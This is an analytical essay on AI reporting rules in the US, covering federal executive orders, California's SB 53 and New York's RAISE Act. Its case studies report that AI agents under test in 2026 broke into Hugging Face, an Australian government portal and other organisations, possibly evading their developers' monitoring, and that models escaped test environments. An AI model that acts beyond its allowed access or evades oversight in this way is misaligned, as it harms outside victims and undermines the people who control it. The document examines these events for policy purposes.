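President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

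Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order therefore relied on compute, with three thresholds:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

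The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. At the price Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The order could therefore have covered the kind of specialised protein model that China's public-opinion test does not cover.

Developers had to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected the weights, since a thief could use them to run the model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done related to biological weapons, the discovery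 of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity, whether or not they trained models on it.

The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computing power to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Biden's message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) justified this as a response to the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The reports would have told officials about some foreign developers who had no duty to file anything themselves.

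Biden required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In principle, officials could therefore have checked what companies told them.

### The proposed rule of 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis" but set no timetable. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence industries, proposed a timetable in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example,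 would have to cover any such activity planned up to 15 October.

The first notice could be a short email. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to cover the subjects in the order but could go further, so officials could have asked what a planned model was for. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

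Some technical details would have affected who had to file. Training involves many steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, and the bureau counted each step as two operations. A developer that counted each step as one might calculate 6 × 10^25 operations for its run and think itself exempt, when the official figure was 1.2 × 10^26. The definition of training included later fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but the rule did not specify whether a company had to add this to the total for the main run. The bureau also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre and raised the minimum speed of its connections. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

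The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The number could be zero because the rule was written for the next generation of models, and its training threshold of 10^26 operations was more than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

### Why the look ahead matters

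A large cluster can finish a training run between two quarterly reports. Suppose a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second achieves 30 per cent of it:

10^20 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

If the run starts on 16 April, it ends around 25 May. When the bureau learns of it depends on the kind of report and on when the developer makes its plans.

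| Kind of report | Notice due | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Past activity only | 15 July | 51 days after the run ends |
| Six months ahead, developer decides by 15 January | 15 January | 91 days before the run starts |
| Six months ahead, developer decides between 16 January and 15 April | 15 April | The day before the run starts |

If the developer had to report only past activity, it could train the model and release it to the public before officials knew of the run. On a cluster a tenth the size, the same run would take more than a year, so officials would learn of it from those reports while it was still under way. Reports of planned runs therefore become more important as clusters grow.

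Even under the six-month rule, a developer that decided late could finish a run before having to report it. If it decided on 20 April to start on 1 May, it would finish around 9 June but would not have to notify the bureau until 15 July. A large run is unlikely to start so soon after the decision. The duty to report clusters would also have helped, since the bureau would probably already know who owned a cluster big enough for the run.

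### What the department collected, and the objections

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models, without waiting for the rule. It later confirmed that it had collected information this way, but the answers are confidential, and the proposed rule does not give the number of companies surveyed or any findings. The survey reached only companies that officials already knew of, whereas the rule would have required companies to identify themselves.

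Critics questioned the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that Biden had presented the order as a response to broad social harms, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, yet relied on a national defence law for the authority behind section 4.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in the proposed rule that weapons makers, satellite builders and cybersecurity firms already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It added that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons. In its press release, the bureau called resistance to cyberattack and misuse imperative for national defence.

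This defence is stronger for some questions than for others. The Act expressly allows studies of what American industry can supply, which would easily cover a count of developers and clusters. Safety tests on a public chatbot are further from that purpose, although the government has a military interest in knowing whether such a model helps people make biological weapons. No court is known to have settled the matter.

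The objection about cost is weaker. If all 15 companies had to file, the bureau's estimate comes to about 333 hours a year each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The bureau described all of them as well-resourced technology companies, and a single training run at the threshold would cost tens of millions of dollars. Even if filing took several times longer than the bureau estimated, it would still be a small expense.

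The security of the data was a more serious problem. The collected answers would show where the largest clusters were, who held the most valuable weights and how those weights were protected. A foreign intelligence service would want all of this. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence, but the ban would not prevent hackers from stealing them.

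### Revocation and voluntary access

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The bureau had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly notices never began. The first known models above 10^26 operations appeared soon afterwards and could have offered a chance to learn how well the notices worked.

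The new administration wanted fewer rules, including at the state level. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists a January 2025 order on reducing regulatory burdens, a December 2025 order against state AI regulation, and a March 2026 framework recommending that Congress adopt a single federal approach. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California and New York kept their AI laws.

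Concern about hacking then led the federal government to partly return to monitoring AI developers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked for access up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew it on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

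The order rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to learn about advanced systems without a formal approval process.

Access lets officials run their own tests, but it comes much later than a notice of a planned run. If the developer in the example above released its model on 25 November, officials could expect access from about 26 October, five months after training ended. Under the 2024 rule they would have heard of the run by 15 April. If a developer kept the model for internal use, there would be no release date to determine when access starts, and any developer could decline to take part.

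Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it.

### The White House accord and the task force

After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the administration asked companies to supervise themselves more closely. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

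Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. The auditors' reports go to the board committees, and officials have no right under the accord to see them, so the accord creates no filing.

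CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date.

A federal reporting system may follow. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due in 120 days, in February 2027. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders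 told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at their first official meeting.

Clayton has since said that the task force is considering compulsory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims instead of waiting for their assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Both men were mainly discussing problems that arise once a model exists.

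### Proposals for a federal law

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials could learn from such disclosures about internal use, which the June order does not cover because it is tied to a model's release date.

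By November, Congress was considering several competing AI safety proposals, including some for licensing. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had privately circulated. The bill builds on an Anthropic framework that covers developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research is above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to tell it of any imminent risk of a listed kind.

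That last duty would give officials a warning from someone other than the developer, which the 2024 rule did not provide for. The department could also ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. But the main duties in Baker Botts's summary begin with testing, after a model exists, and none requires notice of a planned training run. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, at a time when the states were the only American governments that required filings from frontier developers.

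## California: reports on internal use and incidents

California regulates frontier developers through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. In summer 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers. The state concluded that the best-known break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

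### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to have safety protocols in place before training. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that it would have required audits and banned the release of some models.

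After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put it into practice. Companies would choose their own safety measures but have to disclose them.

Legislators then narrowed the new bill to address opponents' objections. The most important changes for filings, as listed in the committee's analysis, are below.

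| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Incidents | Some categories did not depend on harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
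| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits were to start in 2030 because the auditing industry was young and needed time to grow. When legislators dropped the audits, they removed most of the verification from the bill. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it.

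### The four documents

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four kinds of document. Companies publish two on their own websites and send the other two to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days | Everyone |
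| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they release a new or substantially changed model | Everyone |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it on |

Computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and another 4 × 10^25 afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Heim and Koessler would have left out the 4 × 10^25. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone.

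The safety framework explains how a company handles catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, when it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get round human oversight. The committee pointed out that the bill sets no standard for any of these. A company could adopt weak safeguards, describe them accurately and comply. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't.

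The transparency report is the only one of the four documents that must state a model's intended uses. It must also give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The report on a large developer's model lets the public compare the company's stated uses for the model with the risks the company sees in it. Patent applications and entries in the European register do not offer this comparison. But the report is due only at release, and the law does not count giving a model to outside testers as a release. Companies can also meet the requirement with the "system cards" that many already publish, so officials may learn little beyond what would have been public anyway.

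Anything earlier has to come from the other two documents.

### Summaries of internal use

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its frontier models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies Cal OES in writing.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 2 January and its engineers start using it on 5 January. The company assesses the risks in February, sends its quarterly summary on 31 March and releases the model on 1 May. Cal OES would first hear of the risks 85 days after internal use began and 31 days before release. If the company never released the model, the summary might be the only document the state received about its risks. No other law described so far provides for regular reports of this kind.

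The law specifies little about what a summary must contain. The phrase "any assessment" does not clearly oblige a company to carry out an assessment each quarter. However, a company's framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, and a company that promised quarterly assessments there would have to do them. The law also doesn't define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model is different from using it and leave out risks that arise during tests.

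A summary can also be out of date when it is sent because of the drift that Kwon and Casper describe. One sent on 31 March could accurately report an assessment from January, but by then staff might be using a substantially different system. The regular schedule helps only if the company reassesses the system when it changes.

SB 53 does not require a summary to cover any of the four subjects that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends. The table below applies these subjects to a hypothetical coding agent that a developer's engineers use. The middle column shows sentences that might satisfy the law.

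| Heading | A summary that might satisfy SB 53 | A summary that would help an official |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "The model is below our threshold for cyber risk." | Its scores in hacking tests, with the date and the version tested |
| Use | "Staff use the model for software development." | 400 engineers use it, and it can change code and launch training runs without approval |
| Safety measures | "We have put appropriate safeguards in place." | A second model checks every action, and people review the ones it flags |
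| Responsibility | "Our safety team oversees internal use." | The named executive who approved the permissions and can withdraw them |

The right-hand column would also address some of Kwon and Casper's concerns about internal models, because an official couldn't tell from the vague version what the agent had permission to do. Expert advisers whom Newsom appointed in September 2026 have since recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A rising figure would suggest that a company was handing more of its research to its own models. The figure would also be easier to compare from one quarter to the next than a paragraph of prose.

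Companies would object that more detailed reports would be a bigger target for thieves, and the state would need people who could understand them. SB 53 partly addresses the concern about theft, because Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need and protect the reports from intruders. But the law gives Cal OES no power to ask follow-up questions, see the full assessment or inspect the model. It requires the office to review incident reports and lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but it has no similar provisions for the summaries. A summary could therefore meet every requirement without anyone reviewing it or sharing it outside Cal OES.

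### Redaction and confidentiality

A developer can remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full version for five years. The law does not expressly give any office the right to see that version, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

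Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports sent to the state are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets the public request official files. Legislators reasoned that publishing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. This will give the public a first official account of the number and kinds of incidents, but there will be no equivalent report on internal use. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, Cal OES may struggle to describe an incident in detail without revealing which company was involved.

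### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, failing to follow its own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

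A $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. The European Commission could fine the same company about 600 times as much. California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so it does not cover smaller ones that hide an incident, even though they have the same duty to report. SB 53 does not let the state stop a release or shut down a model.

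The law relies partly on employees to reveal what companies leave out. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

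Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the concerns with directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee accuses.

Whistleblowing has some advantages over the filings, since an employee can describe a danger before anyone gets hurt and can report that a company's summary is wrong. But the strongest protection goes to employees who work on safety. A software engineer who notices something strange may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although contractors who test or maintain a model may see just as much as employees.

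### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

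A catastrophic risk must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

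If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition until it led to a death or injury. By then the thieves might have been running the model for months. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but this part covers a theft only after it has caused harm.

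The law's chapter on whistleblowers keeps a slightly wider definition of an incident. It includes the theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even if the model is below the frontier threshold. This affects which employees are protected but does not widen the company's duty to report.

Developers must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES gives the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it was connected with internal use. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can file confidential reports through the same website as developers. The office may read these public reports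 but does not have to.

A short form gets a warning to the state quickly but is less useful for finding out what went wrong. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the laws of California, New York and Illinois for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents but has no similar rule for records of what a model did during an incident.

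### Who knew about the 2026 break-ins, and when

The first serious test came from agents that their developers were evaluating. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, along with the other disclosures that summer, shows how long the news took to reach the people concerned.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An AI agent under test entered an Australian government portal |
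| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April |
| 10 September | The Australian government learned of the June break-in |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Under any incident law, a developer can't report an incident it has not noticed. The deadline in SB 53 starts only at discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. If the law had covered the attack and 20 July counted as the date of discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

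In the Australian case, the government learned of the break-in much later, 84 days after it happened. If the developer had noticed it on the first day, a 15-day deadline would have ended on 3 July, but the report would have gone to Cal OES. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, and it does not list foreign governments among those to whom officials may pass a report. Australia would have depended on an American agency to forward the news.

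### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The wording of the definition may explain why.

| Part of the definition | The attack on Hugging Face | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | No known death or injury | No |
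| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is a listed kind of conduct, but the known harm was far below the threshold | Probably not |
| Loss of control | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but there was no known death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | Depends on how the agents evaded OpenAI's monitoring, and how much risk that showed | Arguable |

The answers on the first three parts are the same for the Australian break-in, since nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

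The law sets a minimum size for catastrophic risk but does not repeat it for catastrophic harm. The more natural reading is that the risk has "materialized" only when the large harm happens, and the state's conclusion suggests that officials read it this way. But one could argue that an attack that grew out of a catastrophic risk counts even if it did little damage.

The deception clause is the only one that could apply even if nobody outside the company was harmed. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit such deception. If the agents deceived OpenAI as well as attacking an outside company, the exclusion would be a weak defence.

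Two other conditions would still be difficult to establish. The event must involve deception, but an agent can get past a barrier without deceiving anybody. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how to measure an increase. Officials may have decided that the attack fell short on one of these points. The developer judges this first, however, because its report must explain why the event qualifies. If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, it need not send a report.

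OpenAI had already notified the EU of the same attack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. On the state's reading, the company did not have to report it to California, where it is based. OpenAI knew the same facts in both cases, so the difference lies in the definitions.

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower SB 53 over SB 1047 had been a mistake. Some of SB 53's defects do come from changes legislators made in 2025, under which several kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. A wider definition of an incident might have covered the attack without a new board or a ban on releases.

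The internal-use summaries might have given some warning, but they were poorly timed. A company reporting by calendar quarter would have sent one at the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the next at the end of September. The June summary would have helped only if the company had assessed the risk of its agents reaching external systems during tests, and had counted tests as internal use.

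### The Carnegie study

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the most detailed examination of the law in practice, *Trust but Verify* by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, on 10 November 2026. It treats SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so requiring companies to disclose what they know should improve later decisions.

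Singer and his colleagues think much depends on choices California makes now, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. They say the state still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law a critical first step and say more should follow.

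Carnegie describes the general "trust but verify" approach as empowering public bodies to check companies' claims, which is more optimistic than the text of SB 53 warrants. The law makes Cal OES review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but its text supports Kwon and Casper's finding that officials have no independent means of verification. Stanford Law School is more critical than Carnegie, concluding that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions" where safety would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This is a fair description of the frameworks, but less so of the incident reports, which concern events that have already happened.

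One contributor to the Carnegie study now works at Cal OES, and others have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The move to Cal OES is encouraging because the office will need people who understand the reports it receives.

California will soon have to consider Carnegie's question about which companies to cover. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only advise, but a definition that met both criteria would make it easier for California to add a filing before training.

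### Changes since the break-ins

OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 in August 2026. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), he also signed one law on organisations that assess AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors. Neither law changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

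The experts Newsom appointed published their recommendations on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also widen the range of incidents that developers must report, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports.

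A developer that traced an attack on 20 July would have to report it by 22 July under the new deadline, or by 23 July under New York's law, which takes effect in January and allows 72 hours. Either would be a large improvement on 4 August. But widening the definition matters more, because a shorter deadline has no effect on events that the definition leaves out.

Widening the reporting requirement too far would create other problems. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Requiring developers to report every contained attempt as well could overwhelm Cal OES. Companies might also test less if each failure led to a report, a danger Kolt and colleagues raised. A rule covering any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computer system would avoid much of this. It would cover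 the Hugging Face and Australian portal incidents, and officials could apply it without estimating damage or deciding whether the model had been deceptive. Developers could include contained escapes in the quarterly summary.

A shorter deadline would also work better if developers had to tell the victim. The Australian government needed the information more urgently than Cal OES did, because only the portal's operators could check what the agent had changed.

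CalMatters reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI the same week the recommendations came out, seeking to hold the company legally responsible for its agents' attacks. Lawsuits can uncover documents that were not in any filing, but they take far longer than 15 days.

Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reported that, in early December, Newsom was planning another executive order so that state agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

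SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, even if companies report only to the federal government. If the Super Intelligence Force does introduce mandatory reporting, developers might stop filing incident reports with California, and the state would depend on federal officials to share the reports they receive.

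## New York and Illinois: registering developers and auditing them

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, negotiated with legislators, that brought the law closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. They also define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack either.

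New York adds a register of large developers and an office to run it. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits.

### Where New York departs from California

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, differs from SB 53 on several points that affect what officials learn.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers, at least every two years |
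| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Changing the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The company notifies the state | The office must agree |
| Passing those summaries to other agencies | No provision | Allowed |
| Incidents reported under an equivalent federal rule | No copy to the state | Copy to the state at the same time |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
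| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on safety | None in the Act |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer concludes that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a security team finds logs at 9 a.m. on a Monday that point strongly to such an incident, and finishes investigating the following Monday. The developer must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, four days before the investigation ends, though it can amend the report later. In California it would have at least 15 days after finding the logs.

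The internal-use summaries may arrive more slowly. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which contains the new office, wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review (2026). An assessment from early January might therefore not reach officials until the end of April. The office may then pass the summary to other agencies and must consider sending it to the Attorney General.

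New York's rule on federal reports avoids a gap in California's law. If the federal government makes incident reporting compulsory and New York accepts the federal rule as equivalent, developers will still have to send the state a copy of each report.

New York left out California's protections for whistleblowers. Attorney General Letitia James has partly filled this gap with an online portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

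### The disclosure statement

The Act forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The required contents appear in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* and in the amendment itself:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business;
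- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three people who will answer questions from the office and other government bodies.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50 per cent or more, and many would have no such owner.

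The statutory list does not include the company's models, their intended uses or the harm they could cause. The public or the state gets that information from the transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports that New York copied from California.

The renewal rules, like the statement itself, have little to do with models. A developer must file again after two years, after a material change to the information it gave, or when it transfers ownership of a frontier model. A private developer would probably have to update its statement if an investor bought 6 per cent of the company, but would not have to if it trained a model that could help design a biological weapon. Because the statement need not name any models, the office may have no record of a model whose transfer triggered a renewal.

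Officials can still use the statement to find out who controls a company, including any large foreign investors, and whom to call in an emergency. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. Officials in other states could use the list to see which developers accept that the law covers them.

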